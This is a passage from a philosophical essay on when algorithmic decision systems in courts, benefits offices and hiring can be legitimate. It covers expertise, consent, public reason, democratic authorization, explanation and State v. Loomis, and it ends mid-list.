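How much better depends on what happens when you pick the wrong person. Suppose you would answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time by yourself and the expert would do so 90% of the time. You pick the real expert with probability *q*. If everyone else you might pick is always wrong, deference pays only if

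0.9*q* > 0.7

so *q* must be above about 78%. But if the others are right half the time, it pays if

0.9*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) > 0.7

and *q* only has to be above 50%. Viehoff's requirement therefore looks too strict for questions where a bad adviser is still often right. His basic point survives, since no expert can help someone who has little chance of finding her.

People can often identify technical experts by their results. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. Viehoff argues that moral expertise is different, because the only way to check somebody's moral judgments is to use your own. In a society where people disagree about morality, they will pick different experts, so no expert can establish a claim to political authority, which has to cover nearly everyone. People could all agree to obey whoever holds some title, as children obey their parents without asking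 why, but Viehoff thinks adults would very probably be unwise to do so.

Viehoff's argument concerns rulers who decide what people should do all things considered, and he leaves aside cases where someone else has already set the goal. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease, and obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to do it, then the scientist may have authority over how they do it. In another of his examples, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane and a doctor tells someone else how to resuscitate him. That person should do as the doctor says, even if the doctor has no special insight into whether people have a duty to save lives.

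A system that applies a clear eligibility rule is like the doctor on the plane. A caseworker may be obliged to follow its decisions about who meets the rule, provided that the office has shown her the system's record. She has no such obligation on whether the rule is fair or how many wrongful refusals are worth accepting to prevent fraud. Many systems answer both sorts of question with one output, so a good record on the technical part can lead people to trust the rest more than they should.

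### A habit instead of a duty

Quigley accepts Raz's idea that authorities should help people act on their reasons, but argues that treating directives as final isn't the best way to get that help. Raz makes an exception for experts, so a pharmacologist may use her own judgment about which drugs are safe. Quigley objects that people without expertise can also know that a rule goes wrong in their own case.

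Quigley imagines a government that divides its territory into districts during a pandemic and bans travel between them. The ban is reasonable, and so is its slow procedure for exemptions. A woman lives beside a boundary, and her seriously ill relative, a few streets away on the other side, isn't getting proper care. She has no special knowledge of epidemics, so on Raz's view she should apparently defer to the government. Quigley thinks she should obviously go and help.

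Raz allows people to disobey a directive when it is so clearly mistaken that they needn't stop to think about it. Quigley replies that many mistaken directives look suspicious but not clearly wrong. The sensible response to a suspicious directive is to think about it, which a final directive is supposed to make unnecessary.

He proposes a habit of compliance in place of exclusionary deference. Someone driving to work takes the usual route without thinking, but reconsiders if she sees roadworks ahead. Likewise, people should normally follow a legitimate law automatically, and consider all the reasons when something unusual catches their attention. To guard against bias, they could require themselves to be, say, more than 75% sure before disobeying. If they find that they don't know enough to judge, they should go back to following the law.

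This habit seems better for a benefits office than blind obedience. A caseworker with the habit would process most files as the system directs, but would stop if an amputee's form said "none" under foot problems. Raz could reach the same result by saying that the system has no authority over files with mistaken entries. But the caseworker can only discover that a file has a mistaken entry by thinking about it, so the two views lead to much the same conduct in practice.

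The habit works only if the right things trigger it. The weaker judges who overrode the mid-Atlantic city's bail tool, for instance, gave too much weight to facts that predicted little. A threshold of 75% doesn't help a judge who feels 90% sure and is usually wrong. Quigley's argument is stronger when the person can point to a definite fact that the rule or the system has missed than when she only has a feeling about the case.

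### If only results matter

Instrumentalists about legitimacy think that deciding well is enough to give a right to decide. As Stone and Mittelstadt describe the view, power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends and no feasible alternative could achieve them better. This view supplies Estlund's missing premise.

Instrumentalists can reply that if you took over your friend's finances, she would lose control of part of her life and never learn to handle money, and that these harms may outweigh the better returns. This reply works less well for the friend who manages a child's inheritance, since his own independence matters little there. An instrumentalist could add that letting people seize accounts whenever they feel sure of doing better would have terrible results overall, because most of them would be wrong. That is true, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. You would still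 be overstepping even if you were one of the few who were right and nobody ever copied you. The same goes for the clerk who secretly alters court files and frees only harmless people.

Instrumentalism also requires a decision system to outperform every other feasible arrangement, including better-staffed offices and simpler rules, not just the caseworkers. Legitimacy could then pass from one developer to another whenever someone released a more accurate product. The expense and disruption of switching would slow this down, but a claimant's obligations would still depend on a product comparison that she has no practical way to make.

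### Good advice, permissible use and a duty to obey

A system gives good advice if people who follow the advice do better than they otherwise would. Software can do this even if nobody has authorized it. For example, a claimant could use a chatbot to check whether the office was right to refuse her. If the chatbot is reliable, she has a reason to believe its answer, but that answer doesn't oblige the office to pay her.

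Using a system to exercise power requires more justification, but it doesn't always require legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of laws against murder in apartheid South Africa. Preventing murder was reason enough for the regime to enforce those laws, even though it had no right to rule and enforcing them didn't give it one. Similarly, suppose a contractor's system has been deciding benefits claims without any legal basis, and switching it off today would leave thousands of people without money for food. The benefits office may keep the system running while it arranges a replacement, but the emergency doesn't give the contractor a right to the role.

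A duty to obey, by contrast, can exist even when the decision is wrong. Estlund uses the jury as his model. If a properly run trial convicts someone, the jailer has a duty not to release him, even if the jury made a mistake (within limits). This duty depends partly on how accurate jury trials generally are. A court that decided guilt by flipping a coin might treat all defendants equally, but nobody would have much reason to respect its verdicts. Yet a jury doesn't have to be the most accurate method available. If a computer model predicted guilt better than jurors do, the jailer would not have to free every prisoner it classified as innocent. Estlund thinks democratic laws bind people in a similar way. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, also argues that sound outcomes can't completely explain the authority of democratic decisions.

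So being the best available decision-maker is neither necessary nor sufficient for having authority. Accuracy is still relevant to who should fill a post. Viehoff separates the claim that people must obey experts because they are experts from the claim that offices whose authority is justified on other grounds should go to experts. He denies that experts have a right to such posts, but says that voters and institutional designers may consider expertise when filling them.

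Suppose a legislature has validly given the benefits office the power to order repayments, and the office is choosing between two systems to calculate them. Accuracy is an excellent reason to choose the more accurate one. If the office chooses the less accurate one by mistake, claimants should normally still pay the amounts the office orders until somebody corrects them. The more accurate system's figures do not by themselves oblige claimants to pay anything.

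## Who or what could authorize an algorithmic decision-maker?

An organization with the legal power to make a decision can argue that it is also free to choose the tools it uses to make it. A benefits office with a valid power to order repayments doesn't need a new law to calculate them with a calculator, and it could argue that other software is no different. An employer can make the same argument about software that screens job applicants, and a court can make it about risk scores. If this argument is right, most organizations that adopt a decision system already have all the authorization they need.

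### Inherited power and new power

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. One of his objections is that these calls don't meet any real need for legitimation. As Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) explain in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, he reasons that an institution needs democratic legitimation if, for example, it coerces people or pervasively affects their lives, but that AI always works inside an institution that already has such power. On this view, a court that could jail people before it had risk scores needs the same justification now as it did then.

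Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the newness of a relation of power matters, not how coercive it is. They argue that the risk tool COMPAS created new relations of power in two ways. Its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state. Judges' power also changed, because they could now rely on complex, opaque scores.

Suppose a court buys a risk tool from a company that has chosen the target, the factors and the cut-offs, and keeps the formula secret. If the company labels everyone with a risk above 20% "high risk", and judges routinely jail people with that label, the company has in effect set bail policy without authorization, even though a judge signs every order. Stone and Mittelstadt seem right about this court. Their case would be weaker if the court had chosen the target and cut-offs itself and could inspect the formula, because the company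 would then be more like a laboratory that tests blood samples for the police.

A paper checklist can create a new power, even though purchased software may not. If a committee of judges writes its own five-line checklist and the court's other judges may ignore it, very little changes, since judges have always been free to share rules of thumb. If the committee makes the checklist binding, each judge loses some power and the committee gains the power to settle thousands of cases in advance. The committee then needs new authorization, unless the law already lets the court make rules of this kind for its judges.

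In both courts, authorization depends on whether the original grant of power left the decision to the people who now make it. Stone and Mittelstadt's account needs some limit like this. They say a substantially different way of deciding can create a new relation. But a court that starts giving judges typed summaries of police files also changes how they decide, and it probably doesn't need fresh authorization.

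Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that under German constitutional law, the state may interfere with freedom or property only if a statute explicitly allows it. The officials who do so must also owe their appointment, directly or indirectly, to a government that parliament chose. Private bodies can exercise delegated public power only with a special justification, such as superior expertise. A company's better forecasts could therefore be a reason to delegate a task to it, but someone entitled to delegate the task would still have to do so.

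Wielinga and Buijsman raise two more problems for Himmelreich. First, some institutions are powerful only because of their algorithms. A search engine, for example, had no power over what people read before it had its software, so it had no such power to pass on. Second, civil servants sometimes adopt a system without a policy decision by their government, as researchers found in Dutch municipalities. A city may have a valid power to check benefit claims, but that doesn't entitle whoever signs the software contract to change how the city checks them.

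General-purpose AI models make it harder to keep the supplier from setting policy. Engel and his colleagues gave four models three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. In two of the dilemmas, Claude's answers favored the sacrifice much less than those of Gemini, Llama and Mistral. When the researchers told the models which moral principles to follow, Gemini's answers changed considerably, while Llama's hardly changed. An office that uses such a model to judge hardship claims may unknowingly adopt the developer's choices about values, and may be unable to reverse them with an instruction.

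*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* questions whether the standards for legitimate human rule apply to algorithms. According to the paper, opaque government is illegitimate because it leads rulers to breach their obligations to the public, and algorithms don't seem to have such obligations. Even if that is correct, the people who install and run a system do have them, so a court or a benefits office still needs authorization to use the software.

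### Consent

Private parties usually gain power over one another by consent, as when somebody signs an employment contract. If a person freely gives up some control because she thinks the arrangement serves her interests, the other party's power is an extension of her freedom. She must know enough to make a considered choice, and she must have a reasonable alternative, or her consent isn't voluntary.

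Many people can't consent to being assessed by a system because they don't know it is happening. An organization can fix this by telling them. Stone and Mittelstadt are less hopeful about technical understanding, because some people will never be able or willing to learn how a complex model works. But consent may not require that much understanding. Like a patient who takes a well-tested drug, a claimant could reasonably agree to an automated decision if she knew what information the system uses, how often it is wrong about people like her, and what she can do if it is wrong about her.

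Making consent voluntary is harder. A defendant can't choose another court. A job applicant may find that every large employer in her field uses screening software. A parent may know of a school that admits pupils without an algorithm but live too far away. People with little money tend to have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is the least likely to be valid.

Suppose the court asks the woman in the county jail to agree to an automated assessment that could release her today. Her agreement is meaningful if she could instead have a hearing before a judge this afternoon, but she would probably sign anything to avoid three more nights in a cell. The court could make her consent more meaningful by offering prompt hearings, but it would then have to pay for them as well as the software, which it may have bought because it couldn't afford prompt hearings.

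Consent also covers only the people who give it, so a passenger in a driverless taxi can't consent for the pedestrians around it. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimize low-stakes systems, where people can reasonably do without what is offered.

### Public reason

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, examines what happens after an organization explains a decision. A bank uses a credit score to refuse a loan, and the customer demands a justification. The bank points to the past success of its machine-learning method. The customer replies that it is unfair to judge him by how other people have behaved. Explaining decisions becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the customer's always do, he can veto even the most accurate and careful system.

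Binns proposes to settle such disputes by public reason, the tradition Estlund works in. The bank would have to defend its system, including the facts it relies on and the values built into it, on grounds that all reasonable people could accept. If landlords have long turned away tenants of a certain religion, an algorithm trained on their decisions may do the same, and no shared principle could justify that. A tenant who used to benefit from the landlords' prejudice would also have no shared principle on which to object when a developer removes it.

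In a democracy, laws against discrimination should already meet this standard, but Binns thinks his test is still useful, because lawmakers can't foresee everything a system will do, and an organization that has to state its goals and limits may discover that it is about to break the law. He also denies that opaque models make the test impossible, because what a system is meant to achieve can matter more than how it reaches each result. If a bank can say only that a neural network produced the decision, the public may conclude that the bank hasn't justified it.

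Stone and Mittelstadt object that shared reasons don't go far enough. John Rawls, the philosopher most associated with public reason, meant it for fundamental questions, such as basic rights and the structure of government. It is much less likely to settle detailed ones. Suppose a court can choose between two cut-offs for the same 1,000 defendants:

| Cut-off | People jailed | Would have failed if released | Jailed needlessly |
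|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Lenient | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The lenient cut-off spares 70 people needless jail and allows 30 more failures. Reasonable people can agree that liberty and public safety both matter and still disagree about which cut-off to use. They may also disagree about the facts, such as how much a week in jail affects someone's job or mental health.

Stone and Mittelstadt allow two possible exceptions. Some systems may have become so important to major social institutions that they raise fundamental questions after all. Others affect only a fairly uniform group, such as the members of one profession, who may share more beliefs. Pretrial jail arguably raises a fundamental question because it takes away a basic liberty. But the court couldn't infer from even a strong shared commitment to liberty whether sparing 70 people is worth 30 failures.

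This objection is less damaging to Binns than it might seem, because he presents public reason as a constraint on decision-makers and only a partial answer. A constraint can be useful without picking out a single best system. Public reason is less useful as a source of authorization, because Joe could defend the same bail decision as Magistrate Smith, with the same impeccable reasons, and still have no standing to make it.

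### Democratic authorization

A vote can settle a disagreement that shared reasons don't resolve. Stone and Mittelstadt follow the philosopher Niko Kolodny in thinking that some limits on freedom are unavoidable when people live together, but that people can object to others having more power than they do over the common rules. Democratic authorization answers this objection by giving every citizen equal influence. It doesn't guarantee better decisions, and Stone and Mittelstadt don't defend it on that ground.

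People can keep roughly equal influence without voting on everything, which would be unworkable for a system with millions of decision subjects. Representatives can decide for them, provided that people choose the representatives in free and fair elections, know which policies they are voting for, and can challenge the decisions and vote the representatives out. Many countries already have institutions that come close to this.

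Voters and most politicians know little about building software, but they can still authorize its use. Stone and Mittelstadt compare decision systems to insurance. Parliaments and regulators decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer must hold and what counts as discrimination. Insurers then set each customer's premium within those limits. In the same way, a legislature could authorize courts to use a risk tool in bail cases and leave the statistics to experts.

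Deciding which questions are technical is hard. A legislature might order judges to release "low-risk" defendants but let the tool's maker decide what "low" means. That would leave much of the policy to the company. To authorize the policy itself, the legislature would have to choose the outcome to predict, forbid certain factors, and say roughly how many people the court may jail needlessly to prevent one failure. Experts could then look for the model that does best within those limits.

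Equal influence doesn't protect a small group from being outvoted. Most voters will never apply for disability benefits or wait in jail for a trial, and asylum seekers usually can't vote at all. Wielinga and Buijsman think that an elected government's order to use a system can keep the system from dominating the citizens it affects, since they had at least an indirect say. But the system could still oppress groups whose views nobody took seriously. They therefore want affected groups to have representatives with real influence over the decision, and suggest paying people to take part.

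Himmelreich doubts that broader participation would help such groups, because the worst-off people lack the time, money and connections to take part effectively. He also thinks it would duplicate existing forms of government and distract the public from other moral problems. Wielinga and Buijsman partly agree. They note that many people on unemployment benefits are unable to work and may be no more able to sit on a committee, so officials would need other ways to learn what they want. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) concede less. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, they describe eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions.

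In practice, the two sides are closer than they sound. Himmelreich wants government agencies to work more democratically, and Stone and Mittelstadt endorse his suggestion of using existing legislatures and regulators. They mainly disagree about whether a court that already has power over bail must ask the legislature again before adopting a risk tool. A court could often avoid the dispute by asking anyway. Kentucky's legislature passed a law requiring judges to consider risk assessments, so nobody there has to infer the authority to use them from a court's existing power over bail.

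No democracy gives its citizens equal influence, because wealth and education affect how much say people have. Stone and Mittelstadt infer that democratic legitimacy comes in degrees. A statute passed after public hearings gives a risk tool more legitimacy than a budget line that few legislators read, and the budget line gives it more than a contract that no elected official saw.

### Legitimate and believed to be legitimate

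Social scientists often use "legitimacy" to describe what the public believes. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) uses it to mean a widespread belief, among people subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. This belief matters because people cooperate more readily with power they accept. Public belief can also put pressure on companies, as campaigns against sweatshops did with Nike and Apple. But Stone and Mittelstadt think the public is especially likely to misjudge decision systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, software looks objective, and companies often keep its workings secret.

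Companies can also imitate public institutions. Meta set up an Oversight Board that reviews some of the company's decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasons. In Abiri's view, procedures like these can make Meta's use of its power less arbitrary, but they can't justify Meta having so much power.

Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, asked people to rate the legitimacy of hypothetical decisions by companies' algorithms, varying the importance of the decision, the safeguards, the data and the outcome. Common safeguards such as notices and impact statements generally made no difference. People rated decisions with good outcomes as more legitimate, and a chance to appeal improved the ratings when the outcome was bad. But most of these gains disappeared if the algorithm used a morally dubious or arbitrary factor, such as race or the day of the week.

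One reason to be careful with such ratings is that outcomes affect them, even though whether a customer gets her loan has no bearing on whether the bank was entitled to decide.

*Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) examined how fair people find different ways of dividing decisions between public officials and software. The researchers recruited 1,598 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about three decisions: where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit, and where to settle refugees. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four divisions of labour between official and software for all three decisions. Participants rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7, without knowing how any particular case turned out.

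| Who decides | All three | Policing | School admissions | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Official with software, always doing their own analysis | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Official with software, usually relying on it | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Software alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

Overall, people most preferred an official who used software but also analysed every case, and they liked software alone the least. Both differed from an official alone by a statistically significant but modest amount, and software alone still scored above the midpoint of the scale. In policing, software alone scored as well as a police officer alone.

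Participants expected the official who did a full analysis with software to be the most accurate, which partly explains that arrangement's high rating. But they considered software alone less fair than an official alone, even though they expected the two to be about equally accurate, so they were worried about more than mistakes.

People rated an official who usually relied on the software about the same overall as one who worked without it, though lower for school admissions. An office could therefore automate most of its decisions and lose little public approval, as long as an official remained nominally in charge, but that approval wouldn't make the arrangement any more legitimate.

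The study has the usual limits, since the cases were imaginary, 63% of participants were men, and the decisions affected nobody. It also measured perceived fairness, and varied how much the software decided rather than who had authorized it.

Other experiments suggest that people like to have a say, but it is less clear why. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a study by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Letting the groups discuss the division and try out alternatives made the algorithm seem fairer, while explaining it did not. Yet 80% of the groups kept the original division. They may have valued the chance to be heard, or they may have found that they couldn't improve on it.

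In an experiment by Engel and two colleagues, participants earned money at a tedious task and paid a 30% tax, which went to organizations on a list of ten. They could spend some of their earnings to influence which organizations received the money. The more influence they were offered, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most believed, correctly, that other participants would choose organizations they liked. Engel and his colleagues concluded that people wanted a say mainly to get the result they wanted. If so, people might fairly easily give up their say to a system they trusted to deliver that result. This would not affect Kolodny's argument for equal influence, which concerns what people can object to, not what they would pay for.

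### Permissible but not legitimate

Stone and Mittelstadt's example of apartheid South Africa shows that an illegitimate regime can still be justified in enforcing laws against murder. A murderer had little ground to complain about being arrested. The Black majority could still object that they had no part in choosing their government, however well the police solved murders. Meeting that objection required a different government, but the objection was no reason to leave murderers alone in the meantime.

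A decision system can be in the same position. Suppose a county's unauthorized risk tool leads to the release of a defendant whom a judge would have jailed. She doesn't want the decision reversed, but she can still object that a company with no standing had power over whether she went home and could have used it differently. The county doesn't owe her a new hearing, but it owes everyone who faces the tool an effort to get it authorized or replace it. Until then, the county shouldn't extend the tool to other decisions or treat good results as proof that it has a right to use the tool.

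Instrumentalists think no complaint remains if the decisions are good enough. Wielinga and Buijsman cite Sune Holm's argument that accuracy and fairness can fully account for the legitimacy of an algorithm that decides which patients to refer to a specialist. The argument is more plausible for referrals than for decisions about jailing people, perhaps because a patient can usually look for another doctor or decline to see the specialist.

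If a system's lack of authorization is a real objection to using it, that objection should sometimes change what an office does. Suppose a benefits office with 10,000 claims can choose between an unauthorized system that gets 9% of them wrong and an authorized one that gets 9.2% wrong. The office should probably choose the authorized system and accept 20 extra errors. If the only authorized option were caseworkers who get 12% wrong, choosing them would mean 300 extra errors, and the decision would be much harder.

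### How large a gain, and how urgent?

Stone and Mittelstadt don't say how large a gain has to be to justify using power without authorization, and a single threshold would make little sense, because an error that delays a payment by a week is much less serious than one that leaves a family without food. The gain needed also depends on what the system has the power to do. A system that can only approve claims, and passes the rest to caseworkers, doesn't refuse anybody, so a smaller gain could justify it.

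The gain from adopting a system without authorization is limited to the errors it prevents before authorization could have been obtained. Suppose the system would prevent 300 errors a year and the legislature could approve it in six months. If the office starts without waiting, it prevents about 150 additional errors, but about 5,000 people have their claims decided by a system that no one with the authority to do so has approved. Later gains don't count because the office could have had them with authorization. If approval would take only a month, starting early would prevent just 25 additional errors.

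This reasoning no longer holds if the legislature has considered the system and refused it. Adopting the system would then override the people with the right to decide, which is worse than acting before they have considered the matter. The office would lose the whole gain every year by waiting, which seems to strengthen the case for going ahead, but only a very serious harm could justify overriding the refusal, such as people starving because the legislature won't act.

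Emergencies are different mainly because delay does more harm. Suppose a flood brings 20,000 claims in a week to an office whose caseworkers normally decide about 200 a week, and the legislature won't meet for a month. By then the caseworkers would have decided about 800 claims, and more than 19,000 households would still be waiting for money. A system that could approve the straightforward claims in a day would do far more good than one that reduced the error rate in an ordinary year. Engel notes that a government has to deal with a crisis even if no legislature anticipated it or wrote rules for it.

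The office should use the system only for flood claims, because the flood doesn't give it a general power to automate its decisions. It should also set a date for switching the system off and ask for approval as soon as the legislature meets. If the legislature approves, the office has authorization from then on. The people whose claims the system had already decided had no say at the time, though many would no doubt have agreed if asked.

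An emergency is a weaker excuse for using the system without permission if the office could have seen it coming. In a region that floods every few years, the office could have asked for permission before the flood. If it didn't, the victims still shouldn't go without money because the office failed to plan. But they would have good reason to object if the office used the same excuse again after the next flood.

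## What are the people decided about owed?

Suppose the legislature has approved the benefits office's system, which gets fewer claims wrong than the caseworkers did. A claimant it refuses can no longer object that it was adopted without proper authority. She may still ask why the system refused her, why it approved a neighbour with the same illness, and who will listen if it made a mistake. The office might reply that it has given claimants something better than answers, namely fewer mistakes, but that reply adequately addresses only some of her demands.

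### Inconsistent decisions and groundless ones

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan draw on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman to distinguish two senses in which a decision can be arbitrary. It can be inconsistent, because the decision-maker had no fixed rule or applied the rule differently across cases, or it can lack a good reason. A coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes can be consistent, but the choice is arbitrary in the second sense because shoe colour has nothing to do with winning races.

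Software is good at applying rules consistently, which also helps people plan their lives around them. But it would apply a groundless rule like the coach's as consistently as a sensible one. Programs that learn from data can also find groundless rules of their own. One system for spotting pneumonia on lung scans had learned to recognize scans from a portable machine, because patients with pneumonia were more likely to have been scanned on one. That clue didn't help at other hospitals.

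Testing for accuracy catches the worst of these rules, but a system can be accurate overall and still refuse a few hundred people because of an accident in its training data. In many countries, a public office that does this has a legal problem as well as a moral one. American law often requires government decisions to have a rational basis, partly because the people refused can't go to a competing government instead.

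Private firms have more freedom, and some philosophers doubt that a single firm's groundless decision wrongs anyone. A lender doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently, so a groundless lending rule is mainly the lender's problem. On this view, the moral trouble starts when many firms use the same rule. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 10% of the time. The chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in ten if they all use the same software. By 2021, more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies were screening candidates with software from one firm, HireVue.

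One way to avoid shutting the same people out everywhere is to keep several models of about equal accuracy and pick one at random for each application. This deliberately brings back some inconsistency, which seems a fair trade in hiring. It suits a benefits office less well, because claimants have no other office to try and somebody would have to tell one of two identical claimants that she was refused by a random draw. The office would do better to find the files on which the models disagree and have a caseworker read them.

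### A fact the form has no room for

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a care assessment in Arkansas that recorded an amputee as having no foot problems. The answer was true in a sense, since the person had no foot, but the software could only count it as a sign of less need. The form had no field for recording the mistake, though anyone in the room could have seen it.

Automating a decision can also stop people from correcting plain errors. A borrower can tell a loan officer that her credit file is wrong, but an online form may give her no way to report it. Uncorrected errors can do serious harm. Over about twenty years, British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on evidence from faulty accounting software.

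An office can often hear objections and still keep the gains from automation. The benefits system gets 900 of 10,000 claims wrong, where the caseworkers got 1,200 wrong. Suppose half of those 900 people appeal, along with 300 people whom the office was right to refuse. A reviewer corrects 300 of the real mistakes and wrongly reverses 30 of the sound refusals. The appeals remove a net 270 errors, nearly as many as the 300 that the system removed. Wang and colleagues are right that appeals use up time the software was supposed to save, but here the office reviews 750 files instead of 10,000.

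What people can reasonably ask for depends on the decision. There is no time for a hearing before a driverless car brakes, and after a flood the office may have to pay first and hear objections later. A claimant who is about to lose her caregiver has a much stronger case for being heard beforehand, because if the decision is wrong, she could go six months without help getting out of bed before it is corrected.

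### The argument for explanation

To object to a decision, a person usually needs to know something about how the office made it. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, argues that understanding also matters for legitimacy. By "algocracy" he means a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
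2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.

So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher compares the danger to an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know that the point is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. He doesn't think knowing that much about their government would be enough for citizens. If a tax authority says only that its software picks out likely evaders, the people it investigates can't question the factors the software used to pick them. They need to know more than the software's general purpose, though not every technical detail.

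The second premise isn't true of every system. A clerk can work out a PSA score by hand from a published list of factors. Danaher means systems that are secret, learn their own rules, or consist of many layered programs. Even for these, he accepts that governments must weigh the loss of understanding against better results and perhaps fairer treatment, since software might be less biased than officials in choosing whom to investigate.

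Lazar bases the demand for explanation on what the public needs in order to control power. Citizens can't hold officials to proper procedures, or withdraw their authorization, unless they can tell what the officials are doing. He imagines a town that picks 1,000 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen, and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She is a constable, but no one, including her, can prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

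On this account, officials owe explanations mainly to the political community and secondarily to the person they decide about. A reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out what rule the system applies, what evidence it uses, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its answer, and who is responsible for it. Officials don't have to explain every decision to everyone.

Lazar's example of why this matters is Robodebt, an automated scheme that relied on averaging people's incomes and sent thousands of Australians demands to repay benefits. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads her $13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have been earning $500 a fortnight while telling the government she earned nothing. To see the error, people need to know the averaging rule, but they don't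 need to understand machine learning.

A common objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would prefer a treatment that works better to one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine is unusual, because trials can show whether a treatment works, and patients generally have good reason to trust doctors who want the same result they do. A benefits office may be unable to test its system as well, and it saves money whenever it refuses somebody. This suggests that, as a rule of thumb, we should demand more explanation from institutions that gain from deciding against people.

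### Human decision-makers are opaque too

Chomanski (2022) replies to Danaher by comparing algorithms with the officials we actually have. He imagines a Queen Oona who judges criminal cases. Ideally, she would weigh the evidence carefully and explain her verdicts accurately. In fact, she is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. Then a sage starts advising her, giving verdicts without explaining them. Independent auditors find that Oona is more accurate with the sage's advice than without it, and would be more accurate still if she always deferred to the sage. Chomanski thinks we should welcome her taking the sage's advice, and even always deferring to it, because we would have welcomed the same accuracy if it had come from an instinct she couldn't put into words.

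He also thinks we would lose less than it seems, because judges' explanations are unreliable. In one study, bail judges said they considered a complex set of factors, including a defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

Even a published explanation may be useless to the people who need it. Learning how an algorithm works takes time and money, which people on benefits are especially likely to lack. Chomanski compares such an explanation to a public consultation that everyone may attend but that is held somewhere only a helicopter can reach. Chomanski still concludes that people have little to lose from such systems and that we should judge the systems mainly by their results, because most voters don't understand how their government makes decisions now, with or without algorithms.

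The research on judges shows that their stated reasons are a poor guide to what moved them, but reasons have other uses. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions require reasons "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". Suppose a judge writes that she set high bail because the defendant had missed two hearings. Even if she was really just following the prosecutor, the defendant's lawyer can check whether he missed them, whether the law allows judges to count them, and whether other people with two missed hearings got the same bail.

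Oona's sage gives the defendant nothing to check. If a witness has confused him with his brother, he can't find out whether the mistake affected her decision. The auditors can tell him how often the sage is right, but not whether she is wrong in his case.

Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, makes a broader case for relying on guidance we don't understand. A child who obeys her parents and stays away from the stove won't get burnt by it, whether or not she knows that stoves are hot. Adults do much the same when they take medical advice, and sharing out the thinking in this way lets people achieve more than they could alone. This is a good defence of taking advice from an opaque system, but Ferreira assumes that the system is guiding people towards worthwhile ends. A refused claimant is subject to the office's decision rather than following its guidance, and she wants to know whether the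 office has made a mistake.

### Inner workings or good reasons?

If reasons are useful because people can check them, people may not need to see inside the software. Some philosophers argue that people should ask for a justification, which shows why a decision is correct, rather than transparency, which shows how the software reached it. In one example, software recommends palliative care over chemotherapy for a man with late-stage cancer, partly because of his ethnic group. Learning this wouldn't help him and might lead him to reject good advice. He needs to hear that chemotherapy would probably spoil his enjoyment of food, which matters because he cares more about sharing meals with his community than about living a little longer. His ethnic group was only a proxy for facts like these. Under this proposal, a second program would supply the justification, even if the first reached its recommendation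 differently.

The second program could make a biased decision look respectable. Suppose a bank turns down a Black applicant with a credit score of 680 and tells him by letter that it requires 720. It turns down similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either cut-off would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everybody. Defenders of justification reply that an auditor who compared the bank's letters would notice the two cut-offs, whereas finding race among the model's inputs wouldn't prove that the bank had treated anyone unfairly. That may be true, but the applicant sees only his own letter, so he depends on somebody doing the audit.

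The proposal also assumes that a human official reads the justification and bases the decision on it. If officials approve whatever the software recommends, the software is only supplying reasons for a decision the office has already made, and a claimant who proves those reasons false may not get the decision changed.

The office could deal with this by binding itself to the reasons it gives. If a claimant shows that the stated reason is false, or that the office doesn't apply it to other people, the refusal should lapse until the office can give a better reason. The office could still use an opaque model to choose which files to examine more closely, but it would refuse a claim only if a caseworker could point to a ground for refusal in the eligibility rules. It would probably lose some accuracy, because the model will sometimes be right about a claim when no caseworker can find such a ground.

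### *State v. Loomis*

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered some of these questions in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had been convicted of two charges connected with a drive-by shooting: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included risk scores from COMPAS, and the judge cited them in giving him six years in prison and five of extended supervision. Loomis made three objections:

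- the formula was a trade secret, so he couldn't examine how accurate it was
- he had a right to an individual sentence, not one derived from how other people had behaved
- the tool improperly took account of his sex

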